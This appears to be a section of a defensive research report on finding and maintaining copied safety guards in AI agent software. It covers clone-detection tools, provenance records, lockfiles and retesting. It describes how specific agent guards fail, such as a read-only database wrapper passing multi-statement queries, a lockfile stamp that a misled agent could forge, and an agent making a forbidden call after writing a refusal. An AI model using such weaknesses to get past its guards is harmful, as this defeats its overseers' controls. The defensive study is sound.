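A syntax tree represents a program's structure, such as a refusal that happens only under a certain condition. Comparing trees ignores layout and can match code even when many tokens differ. It can still miss a type 4 clone, because a check that accepts good paths and one that refuses bad paths may have different trees even if they allow the same files. Other methods compare how data and decisions flow through the program, but according to *HyClone* (2025) they take too much computation for large collections.

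### Telling repaired copies from unrepaired ones

Suppose the `!` in the example was a bug and the upper line is the repaired version. If the line were part of a function with 100 tokens and no repeated sequences, the one-token repair would leave 96 sequences in common, for a similarity of 96/101, or 0.95. The longer the function, the more alike the repaired and unrepaired versions look. Similarity can therefore help find copies of a guard, but it can't show which copies have the repair.

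A search for unrepaired copies needs a separate test for the patch. MOVERY, a tool from 2022, uses roughly this rule:

> report a function if it contains the flawed lines and lacks the lines that the patch added

If a repair adds `p = resolve_links(p)` to a path check, the rule reports copies that have the old lines but not the new one. It can give a false alarm if a copy's owner fixed the problem another way.

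VUDDY (2017) is an earlier and simpler tool. It takes the functions from which a patch deleted lines, replaces the names with placeholders, and looks for functions with the same hash. The repaired version normally has a different hash, so a match also suggests that the repair is missing. But any edit beyond renaming hides the copy, and a patch that only adds lines may give VUDDY nothing to search for. MVP, MOVERY and V1scan also compare the specific lines a patch changed. *FIRE* (2024) rates MVP and MOVERY as much better than VUDDY at handling edits, but slower. The FIRE tool first filters out functions with quick comparisons of tokens and syntax trees, then traces data flow only in the functions that remain.

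In *Recurring Vulnerability Detection*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran all five tools on versions of 600 popular C and C++ projects. Security experts checked the results and counted 4,569 cases in which a known flaw recurred. Recall is the share of these cases that a tool found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

| Tool | Recall, exact copies | Recall, renamed | Recall, edited | Precision, all types |
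|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUDDY | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| MVP | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| MOVERY | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| V1scan | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| FIRE | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Edited copies made up 63% of the cases, so recall on them matters most. VUDDY's recall on edited copies was 0.28, and all of its matches came from patches that changed several functions, where one unedited function was enough for a match. When a patch changed only one function, VUDDY found none of the 1,421 edited copies. Many guards are a single function, so VUDDY would probably miss nearly all edited copies of them.

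Only 592 of the 4,569 cases were in a different project from the original flaw. The rest were in other versions of the same project, so the table provides less evidence about copying between projects than its size suggests. Replacing too many names and text strings with placeholders caused about a quarter of the false alarms that Cao and colleagues analysed, more than any other single cause.

They then built AntMan, which reached a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.85 on the same data. That is well above the other five tools, but they designed AntMan after studying those tools' errors on this data. Results for Java also favour newer methods. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulPA*, found 90 new flaws in 26 Java applications with a tool that tracks how a program uses several related objects. Seven existing tools, including VUDDY, found 13 between them.

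### Searching by meaning

A language model can turn a function into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for functions with similar purposes. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to find functions that resembled known flawed ones. It discarded any candidate closer to the repaired version than to the flawed one. It then gave Claude Sonnet 4 the flawed function, the repaired function and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate still had the flaw.

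VulCoCo reported 225 functions in ten open-source projects, and the researchers confirmed 127 (56%) as flawed clones. FIRE found 17 clones with no false alarms, and a hash search found none. The paper gives VulCoCo's recall as 100%, but only because its list of true clones was limited to those that at least one tool had found. The researchers also sent 400 fixes to 284 projects, which merged 75 and closed 89. Most of the closed fixes were for code that the project contained but did not use.

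This approach has particular weaknesses with guards. Many guards are very short, and Bui and colleagues left out the shortest 5% of known flawed functions because short functions are often ambiguous when cloned. In a test with artificial clones, VulCoCo's false alarms occurred when the flawed and repaired versions differed by only one or two lines, as in the path checks above. In one of the ten real projects, the model didn't recognise what a patch had repaired and reported a different, plausible flaw instead.

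The choice of embedding model can change the results substantially. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) used a language model to summarise functions from blockchain programs, then compared the summaries using three embedding models and a threshold of 0.8. One model correctly identified 31% of the clones and 84% of the non-clone pairs. Another identified 85% of the clones but 28% of the non-clone pairs. CodeBERT, which had been trained on source code, identified 93% of the clones but misclassified every non-clone pair as a clone. Anyone using such a search therefore has to retest the threshold for each embedding model.

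### INFRASCOPE

Developers can also make the same mistake without copying any code. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) introduces INFRASCOPE, a system that starts from one known flaw and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. The researchers first measured whether AI projects were similar enough to make this search worthwhile.

The sample contained 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software, 373 of which (54%) were mainly for running agents. It included 124 repositories created in 2023, 142 in 2024, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. The search excluded archived projects and could not find deleted ones, so it probably undercounted the early years and made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

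Of the 53 agent projects created in February 2026, 36 resembled OpenClaw, nine partly resembled it, and eight did not. This resemblance does not establish that the 36 projects shared code. Only six OpenClaw-like projects were among the 428 repositories last updated in March, which suggests that most of the 36 stopped receiving updates within weeks. If so, nobody is likely to repair any guards they contain.

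Dong and colleagues also collected 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects. The same kinds of flaw recurred in software with the same function. For example, they counted 13 cases of bypassed access controls across four projects and nine cases of unsafe model loading across five.

INFRASCOPE searches in three stages, each with its own agent:

1. The modelling agent describes the known flaw in general terms, including what triggers it, how untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation and which check is missing. It also divides the target project into parts by function and maps which parts call each other.
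2. The inspection agent starts with the parts that do the same job as the flawed code, moves on to those directly connected to them, and leaves the rest until last. It keeps a record of the files and ideas it has already ruled out, so that it doesn't repeat work when its context fills up.
3. The verification agent checks each candidate against the code and, where it can do so safely, runs a test in an isolated container.

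The researchers tested INFRASCOPE with eight known flaws and 20 projects. They compared it with Claude Code, which they asked to look for similar flaws, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of conventional code analysis.

| Tool | Candidates reported | True | Precision | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 15 million |
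| INFRASCOPE | 31 | 24 | 77% | 52 million |

INFRASCOPE found almost as many flaws as Claude Code while raising far fewer false alarms and using less than a seventh of the tokens. Its precision is based on only 31 candidates, so the true value could be from about 60% to 89%, but even the low end is well above the other two figures.

All three tools missed most of the flaws. Of the 69 true flaws on the researchers' combined list, INFRASCOPE missed 45, Claude Code 44 and Vulnhalla 59. The tools' reports contain at most 59 true flaws between them, even if none overlap, and the paper does not explain where the other 10 or more came from.

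According to the researchers, INFRASCOPE missed flaws mainly because its search follows the known flaw closely, while the other two tools look more loosely for flaws of the same type. The researchers also limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. In the project with the most misses, it never reached several of the files that contained flaws. When they raised the limit, it reported those flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model since overtaken by newer ones, so the same design would probably find more flaws today.

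The seven false alarms show a problem that better code analysis alone can't solve. Several involved intentionally powerful features, such as a notebook that runs code its authorised user types. Whether such a feature is a flaw depends on who controls the input and which effects the owner accepts, and INFRASCOPE could only infer both from the repository.

Most of the eight known flaws were in ordinary code rather than guards. The closest to a guard was a faulty check on web addresses in the agent platform AutoGPT. It matched six findings in two other agent projects. An unsafe way of loading model files, the same general class of flaw as ShadowMQ, had the most matches, with 12 in three projects.

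In a separate case study, the researchers used INFRASCOPE to search OpenClaw for other mistakes like a published flaw in its approval check for commands. INFRASCOPE found one in the handling of approved commands and another in the permission checks for Discord voice channels. It found a third, in the Android app, only after the researchers corrected its map of the project by hand. The voice and Android code did quite different jobs from the command check, so a search for similar text would probably not have connected them.

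Across the benchmark and the OpenClaw study, INFRASCOPE found more than 20 previously unknown flaws. By the time of the paper, the projects' maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers.

### Guards in another language

Most text-based methods fail when someone rewrites a guard in another programming language. This matters for agents because, according to *ASTELD* (2026), more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations of OpenClaw appeared within three months of it becoming popular. The most prominent early ones were new implementations in Python, Rust, Go and TypeScript.

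*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can trace projects that a coding agent has rewritten, in the same language or another. It starts from 282 real repositories and keeps only rewrites that pass tests of the original's behaviour. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a related pair of projects scores higher than an unrelated pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

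Among the detectors that could handle every project, an embedding model called UniXcoder scored highest, at 0.66. Jaccard similarity on tokens scored only 0.29, which means it was usually higher for independent projects in the same field than for a project and its rewrite. UniXcoder scored 0.83 when both versions were in Java.

UniXcoder ranked the true source first among 20 candidates in 22% of searches. In only 1% of searches, the source also scored higher than independent projects of the same kind normally would. A search can therefore rank the right source first without providing good evidence of copying. The rewriting agents in this experiment worked from descriptions of the code's behaviour and could not see the original code, so a direct translation of a guard may be easier to trace.

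Asking a language model to compare the two versions may not solve the problem. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) cites research in which even advanced language models struggled to recognise equivalent code in different languages, and specialised embedding models did better.

Denylists may be easier to trace across programming languages, since the names of forbidden commands stay the same whether the program is in Python or Rust. Searching for several unusual entries, especially in the same order, could find translated copies that comparing tokens would miss. No published study appears to have tried this on agent guards.

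### Rules written in prose

Copied instructions are easy to find if nobody has reworded them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared Cursor rule files line by line and found that 28.7% of the lines were duplicates. Some came from public template collections and others from the documentation of software the projects used. The count covers all kinds of rules, and few are likely to be guards.

For text with small edits, *From Registry to Repository* (2026) uses a score based on the longest series of characters that two texts have in common in the same order, allowing gaps:

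> similarity = 2 × length of the common series / (length of *A* + length of *B*)

It uses this score to decide which of several published skills with the same name a project copied. A nearly identical copy scores close to 1. "Never delete the backups" and "Treat backup files as read-only" overlap very little, even though either rule should stop an agent from deleting a backup.

Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compare skills' headers, prose and code separately, then combine the results. On their own benchmark, this method found 4.2 times as many type 4 clones as MinHash, a fast way of estimating Jaccard similarity. Starting from 938 skills relevant to security, they found 6,376 related ones. These links are based on similarity and don't establish which skill came first.

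A search that finds a copied rule can't easily show whether the copy is out of date, because prose rules rarely have a published flaw and patch to test for. Code can have the same problem, and none of these methods would flag the Linux path check copied to Windows, because it isn't missing a patch.

### Estimating what a search missed

A search that finds 12 copies of a guard gives no indication of how many it missed. One way to estimate the rest is to plant copies and count how many the search finds. Bui and colleagues made 1,000 artificial clones for this purpose, five from each of 100 flawed functions and their 100 repaired versions, covering all four clone types. For guards, a researcher could plant 50 edited copies in a collection of agent projects. If the search finds 30 of them, its recall is about 60%:

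> estimated real copies = real copies found / recall = 12 / 0.6 = 20

About eight real copies would still be missing. This estimate holds only if the planted copies resemble what developers write, and developers may change guards in ways nobody thought to imitate.

Another way is to run two different searches and compare their results, as biologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice:

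> estimated copies = (found by *A* × found by *B*) / found by both

Suppose one search finds 20 copies, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 copies. The two searches found 25 different copies, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that the searches miss copies independently. Two text-based tools will both miss a guard translated into Rust, so their results overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. A text search is better paired with a search by meaning, or with a person who reads the guards in a random sample of projects.

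Human checking can also find cases that every tool missed. In the C and C++ comparison, the five tools together found 3,834 true cases. The experts then checked earlier and later versions of the affected projects and found another 735, so all five tools had missed 16% of the final total. The real share was probably higher, because the experts did not search projects in which no tool had found anything.

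## Recording where a guard came from and keeping it current

A developer who records a guard's origin when copying it saves later maintainers most of the work of finding copies. Maintainers need more than the origin, though, because even an exact copy can be wrong for its new setting.

### An origin comment

The cheapest record is a comment above the copied code:

```
# Copied from example-agent, src/paths.py, commit 4f2a9c1, 14 March 2026
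# Changed here: added resolve_links
def may_write(path):
```

The commit identifies the exact version. In a clone of the upstream repository, a maintainer can then list every later change to that file with one command:

```
git log 4f2a9c1..HEAD -- src/paths.py
```

The note about local changes matters because an update from upstream could overwrite a deliberate adaptation.

The evidence for origin comments comes from individual cases. Oligo Security used the comment "Adapted from vLLM" to trace SGLang's unsafe code to its source, but the comment did not lead to a fix. Origin comments make checking easier, but someone still has to do it. Comments can also become inaccurate. Chakrabarti cites research from 2007 which found that code and the comments describing it often did not change together.

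### Records that software can read

A program can't do much with a free-form comment. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for describing what a piece of software contains, offers a more regular one. Companies use it for software bills of materials, which list the components of a product. The guidance from SPDX on comments in source files includes tags for marking part of a file, and one of its examples is a function that somebody "copy-pasted from project Bar". For a guard, leaving out the licence and copyright tags, this would look like:

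```
# SPDX-SnippetBegin
# SPDX-SnippetName: may_write from example-agent
# SPDX-SnippetComment: Copied from src/paths.py, commit 4f2a9c1
def may_write(path):
    ...
# SPDX-SnippetEnd
```

SPDX can describe pieces of code as small as one function, but it does not require anyone to record them. Its *Annex I Differences from previous editions (Informative)* calls the use of snippets "completely optional". The guidance on tags is not binding either, and anyone compiling an SPDX document may ignore the tags. SPDX version 2.2.1 is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. An ISO/IEC draft revision includes snippets with their line range and source file.

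SPDX can also describe how a copy relates to other things. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the permitted relationships, several of which suit guards:

| Relationship | What it could record about a guard |
|---|---|
| `copiedTo` | A project or file that received a copy |
| `patchedBy` | A repair |
| `hasTest` | A test that should accompany the guard |
| `hasRequirement` | A condition the guard needs, such as a database setting |

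A separate record of this kind can also go out of date. SPDX's *lineRange* identifies a snippet by its line numbers, so if somebody adds a line above the guard, the record refers to the wrong lines until someone regenerates it. Begin and end tags around the guard avoid this problem because they move with the code.

Official requirements for bills of materials mostly concern whole components. According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, the minimum elements that the US Department of Commerce published in 2021 include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. A pasted function has none of these unless the developer declares it as a component. A company could meet these requirements and still have no record of the guards its developers copied.

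For agent skills, software can now write the record automatically. The `gh skill` command, released in April 2026 (GitHub, 2026), installs a skill and adds the source repository, the version and a hash of the source folder to the skill's header. The record stays with the file when someone copies it to another project, and `gh skill update` uses it to check for upstream changes. This is probably the best way to get records made at all, because it requires no extra work from the developer at the time of copying.

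GitHub's *gh skill* commands can't keep every guard current. A developer who copies one rule or script out of a skill leaves behind the header that records its origin. The update command skips any skill pinned to a fixed version, so a pinned guard doesn't receive upstream repairs. If the owner doesn't name a version, *gh skill install* chooses the latest tagged release, or the newest code if there is no release. GitHub does not verify the skills and warns that they may contain malicious scripts, so a complete origin record doesn't show that a guard is sound.

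### Hashes and lockfiles

A lockfile lists the exact versions of what a project has installed, usually with a hash of each. Programmers have long used lockfiles for packages, and Rel(AI)Build, the tool that *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* presents, applies the idea to agent definitions and skills. Its installer works in four steps:

1. It computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops if this differs from the hash in a central registry.
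2. It scans the file for passwords and keys, and stops if it finds any.
3. It records the file and its origin in the project's lockfile, and stamps the lockfile with a code computed from its contents and a key.
4. It adds the time, user and action to a log.

The author tested the design with deliberate violations. The tool rejected all 10 files altered after registration, all 15 agent definitions that requested tools beyond their permissions, and all 20 commands and paths written to match its denylist. These results show that the checks run and reject inputs designed to fail them, but the author writes that they "carry no information about field effectiveness". The tests did not measure how often the tool misses dangerous commands absent from the denylist or wrongly rejects ordinary ones.

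The stamp can reveal a faulty merge or an accidental edit, but a misled agent could forge it, because by default any program running as the same user can access the key, and a coding agent normally runs as that user. The paper proposes signing with an organisation's own key, which the tool does not yet support.

The log has a similar problem. The paper calls it "hash-chained", which normally means that each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a missing entry breaks the chain. But the paper's checking procedure compares each line only with that line's own hash, so it would not detect a deleted line.

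No lockfile can detect that a guard is stale, because a hash detects only changes and a stale guard is one that nobody has changed. If the registry contains a flawed denylist, the installer will confirm that each project has received an exact copy of it. Once someone discovers the flaw, an organisation can search its lockfiles for the hash and list the affected projects in minutes, but the search will miss copies that somebody has edited.

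Rel(AI)Build also measures how far an agent's instructions have drifted from the last version a person reviewed. It uses Jaccard similarity and fails the automated build when the score drops below 0.60. If no words are removed, a file of 100 different words would need 67 new ones before the build failed, so the score is useful for finding large rewrites but not for noticing a changed safety rule.

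### The reason for a rule

Chakrabarti attributes the build-up of old rules to forgotten reasons, and models the effect as a product of two shares:

> deletion rate at age *a* ≈ share of reasons still recoverable at age *a* × share of instructions that are unnecessary

In the model fitted to the repository histories, the share of instructions whose reasons maintainers could recover halves every 3.1 commits, falling to about 11% after ten. The model also implies that maintainers would never delete 74.5% of the instructions. These figures are inferred from when people deleted instructions, since the histories don't record what anyone remembered.

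In one version of Chakrabarti's experiments with hidden requirements, the model revising the instructions could add a comment to each instruction describing the failure that prompted it, the supposed cause, and what had happened since. The next maintainer received these comments, but the model carrying out the instructions did not.

After 51 rounds, the instruction sets with comments were 1.4% larger than the reference set, and those without comments were 211.3% larger. Both met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions did not help. The reference set met 85.6%, so both versions fell far short of what was possible.

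In another test, maintainers who received comments from unrelated tasks kept the instructions just as short but met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. The wrong reasons apparently led them to delete instructions that were still useful. Recording an inaccurate reason for a safety rule could therefore be worse than recording no reason.

The final experiment used instruction files from 11 real projects. Few real instructions have reasons attached, so a model reconstructed the reasons from each project's history.

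| Version of the file | Average instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developers rewrote it | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers rewrote it | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement that Chakrabarti reports is the difference between the two pruned versions. Compared with the original files, pruning with comments gained only 2.1 percentage points. The main benefit was that the model could remove 17% of the instructions without making the results worse. Oddly, removing just 6% without comments lowered the results by 4.5 points. With a single run on 11 projects, chance may explain some of these differences.

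Cai and colleagues cite Chakrabarti's study as showing that recorded reasons make later removal easier, but did not test this themselves. In their own data on 160 changed rules, the average share of relevant project files that complied rose from 49% over the five commits before the change to 72% afterwards. It peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Developers may have changed the code and the rule together, so the rise doesn't show that agents follow newer rules better. The later decline is still a reason to check a rule again some time after updating it.

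Chakrabarti warns that automatic deletion based on recorded reasons will sometimes remove instructions that are still needed, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding safety-relevant instructions altogether. For a guard, the reason is better used to decide when to review it:

```
Rule:         Ask before every database change.
Reason:       The previous model confused the test database with the real one.
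Review when:  The model or the database account changes.
```

### Assumptions and tests

A guard's assumptions are harder to record than its origin because its author may not have noticed them. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually complete record of such assumptions. It describes a set of rules for a gateway between agents and an application's data. Its threat model lists what the gateway protects, who might attack it and what it does not try to do, such as stop a malicious administrator. The threat model also assumes that the agent can't reach the application's database directly. Because that assumption is written down, a developer who copies the gateway can check whether it holds in the new project.

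OpenPort also comes with tests that forbidden requests fail. Such tests are worth copying along with a guard, but they can contain the same mistaken assumption as the code. Here are two tests for the Linux denylist that protects system settings:

```
assert is_blocked("/etc/hosts")
assert is_blocked(system_settings_folder())
```

The upper test only checks how the guard handles a path as text, so it passes on Windows even though no Windows settings are stored at that path. The lower test looks up where the machine stores its settings and fails, which reveals the problem. Tests are more useful to the next project if they check the outcome the owner cares about rather than the form it took on the author's machine. Dai and colleagues found that few projects have hostile tests to pass on, so the developer who copies a guard will often have to write them.

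An optional part of OpenPort deals with conditions that change after a check. A person may approve an action on Monday that runs on Wednesday, when the data it affects is different. The gateway therefore stores a fingerprint of the relevant data when it requests approval and compares it just before the action:

> run the action only if fingerprint(data now) = fingerprint(data at approval)

A guard could check its own validity conditions in a similar way:

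```
if (operating_system, shell_version, model_name) not in tested_settings:
    stop("This guard has not been tested in this setting")
```

With this check, a copy of the guard on an untested system would visibly stop working instead of running without protecting anything. However, every update would cause an interruption until someone ran the tests. The check would also miss changes that have no version number, such as a new group of users or a vendor replacing a model without changing its name.

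Projects that can't accept those interruptions can retest when particular things change:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model that proposes actions | Written rules, command lists and classifiers |
| Model that judges actions | The classifier, on both harmful and ordinary actions |
| Operating system, shell, database or database driver | Path checks, command checks, read-only modes and sandboxes |
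| From interactive to automated use | Approval prompts and folder trust |
| New tool or MCP server | Whether every route still passes through a guard |
| Text from strangers can reach the agent | Any guard written with only mistakes in mind |

A fixed check needs one run per test case, since it gives the same answer each time. A guard that depends on a model needs many more. If it misses nothing in *n* independent tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about

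> 3 / *n*

with 95% confidence. Sixty clean tests are compatible with a miss rate of 5%, and it takes 300 to bring that down to 1%. The tests should count the actions the agent attempted, because in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments a written refusal sometimes followed a forbidden call.

### A record for one copied guard

Suppose a company copied the read-only guard from Anthropic's reference Postgres server in February 2025. The flaw was already in the code, and a researcher had reported it to Anthropic, but it was not yet public. A full record might look like this, with the company and the copying date invented:

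```
Guard:        Read-only transaction around each agent query
Origin:       Anthropic's reference Postgres server, package 0.6.2
Copied:       3 February 2025, one function, no changes
Purpose:      The agent can read data but not change it
Attacker:     Anyone who can write text that the agent reads
Assumptions:  1. Each request holds one statement
              2. No setting from one request affects the next
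              3. The agent has no other way into the database
Tests:        A. A request to change a test table fails
              B. A request with two harmless reads fails
              C. A setting made in one request is gone in the next
              D. Without the guard, the agent's database account
                 still cannot change a test table
Owner:        Data tools team
Review when:  Upstream publishes a repair or flaw, or archives the project
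              The database, its driver or the model changes
              People outside the company can send the agent text
              Twelve months have passed
```

Most of this record would not have revealed the flaw when the company copied the guard:

| Step | In February 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and version | No | Yes, from 29 May, by comparing the source code |
| Hash of the published package | No, it matched | No, the package never changed |
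| Installing the package instead of copying | No | No, for the same reason |
| Public notice of the flaw | No, there was none | Yes, from August |
| Assumption 1 | Yes, if someone asked what enforced it | Same |
| Test A | No, the guard handled single statements | No |
| Test B | Yes | Yes |

The steps that depend on upstream could help only after someone else had found the flaw. Test B, which takes only a few lines of code, would have exposed it on the first day, while rerunning test A after every update would never have found it.

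Assumption 1 is easy to write down now that the flaw is public. The server's developers relied on it without enforcing it in code, and someone copying their work could easily have overlooked it too. Developers can look for such assumptions by checking, for each line that passes text to another program, what that program will accept. Here the line was `connection.run(query)`, and the program receiving the query accepted several statements at once.

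Test D would not have found the flaw either, but it checks for the restricted database account that Datadog recommended, which would have limited the damage.

### One package or many copies

Projects could skip many of these records if they installed guards as shared packages. When the upstream maintainers fix a package, every project that updates gets the fix, and nobody has to search for copies. Most users of Google's GitHub Action got Gemini CLI's folder-trust fix this way. By contrast, Verdi and colleagues found copies of vulnerable Stack Overflow code, and most still had the flaw.

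Shared code spreads faults as easily as fixes. Users who updated Gemini CLI in February 2026 got its weakened folder check, and so did a fork that imported the change. An older copy would have kept the narrower behaviour, though it already had the underlying flaw.

An attacker who takes over a package can reach its users in the same way. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* lists incidents that it used as sources for its denylist and threat model, including attacks on the JavaScript package ua-parser-js in 2021 and the compression software xz-utils in 2024, and a 2026 incident involving the code editor extension Nx Console. Projects with their own copy of an earlier version don't receive a malicious release.

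| Event upstream | Package with automatic updates | Package pinned to one version | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Arrives | Waits for the owner | Waits for the owner, who may have to adapt it |
| Weaker guard | Arrives | Does not arrive | Does not arrive |
| Malicious release | Arrives | Does not arrive | Does not arrive |
| Project closes | No more repairs | No more repairs | Owner can still repair it |

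Hashes and fixed releases reduce one of these risks. GitHub lets skill owners make their releases immutable, so an attacker who gains control of the repository can't alter existing versions. The attacker could still publish a new version, and anyone who updates automatically would receive it.

A fork can also repair a flaw before its source does, as Zed's fork of the Postgres server did. The time at risk depends on different people in each case:

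> with a package: time until upstream releases a repair + time until the project updates
>
> with a copy: time until the owner learns of the flaw + time to write or adapt a repair

Zed did well because Datadog's engineers sent it a patch. Most owners of copied guards will not be sent one, so Zed's result is not typical. For a project that nobody watches closely, a package is likely to be safer than a copy if upstream is active.

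The choice between a shared package and a copy also depends on the guard. Few projects could maintain their own copy of something as complicated as Roo Code's command check, so a shared package is better while somebody maintains it. A three-line path check has to fit the local folders and operating system anyway, so it is reasonable to copy it with a record of its source and tests. This agrees with Godfrey and Kapser's advice to judge each clone separately.

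Projects could also keep separate guards but share the tests. If upstream added a test for each new flaw, every project that ran the latest tests would find out whether its version failed, however heavily edited. Upstream would have to delay publishing each test until most users had the fix, because the test would reveal the flaw. A malicious test could do harm, so projects should run the tests in isolation. No published study appears to have tried this with agent guards.

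### Notices to the owners of copies

An advisory normally names the original program, so the owner of a renamed fork may never find it. SPDX has relationships that could link one flaw to several programs: `affects`, `doesNotAffect`, `fixedIn` and `underInvestigationFor`. An advisory about Roo Code's approval check could list Roo Code under `affects` and Kilo Code's older extension under `underInvestigationFor` until someone had checked the extension. Kilo's users would then at least know that it might have the same flaw.

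The authors of an advisory can't name copies they don't know about, but they can help the owners of those copies by stating which commit introduced the flaw and which repaired it. An owner who recorded the commit they copied can then use a simple rule:

> the copy probably has the flaw if the copied commit includes the change that introduced it but not the change that repaired it

The rule fails if someone has since edited the affected lines, which is another reason to record local changes. Applying the rule takes a few minutes with a good origin comment and may be impossible without one.

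Contacting owners directly takes more work and often gets no answer. Bui and colleagues, who sent finished fixes, had more success than Verdi and colleagues, who sent reports. A finished fix leaves the owner less to do, which probably explains part of the difference, although the two groups of projects also differed. Public lists of unrepaired copies would also help attackers, so private contact should come first.

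When a project closes, its last release matters more than the notice on its repository. If Anthropic had published its repaired Postgres server as a final version, that version would have protected everyone who installed the latest version by name. Deprecating the package at the same time would have given them a reason to stop using it.

Maintainers can make a closure harder to miss by having the final version refuse to start until its owner changes a setting to confirm they know support has ended. They can also withdraw the package from the registry, so new installations fail. Either step would disrupt people who use the software safely, for example in an isolated demonstration. But when a guard has a known, unrepaired flaw, that disruption is usually better than letting users believe they are protected.

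None of this removes code that developers have already pasted into their own projects. Their best protection is to treat the closure as a reason to review their copy. A company with the record above would have had to recheck its guard on 29 May 2025, nearly three months before Datadog published its account of the flaw.
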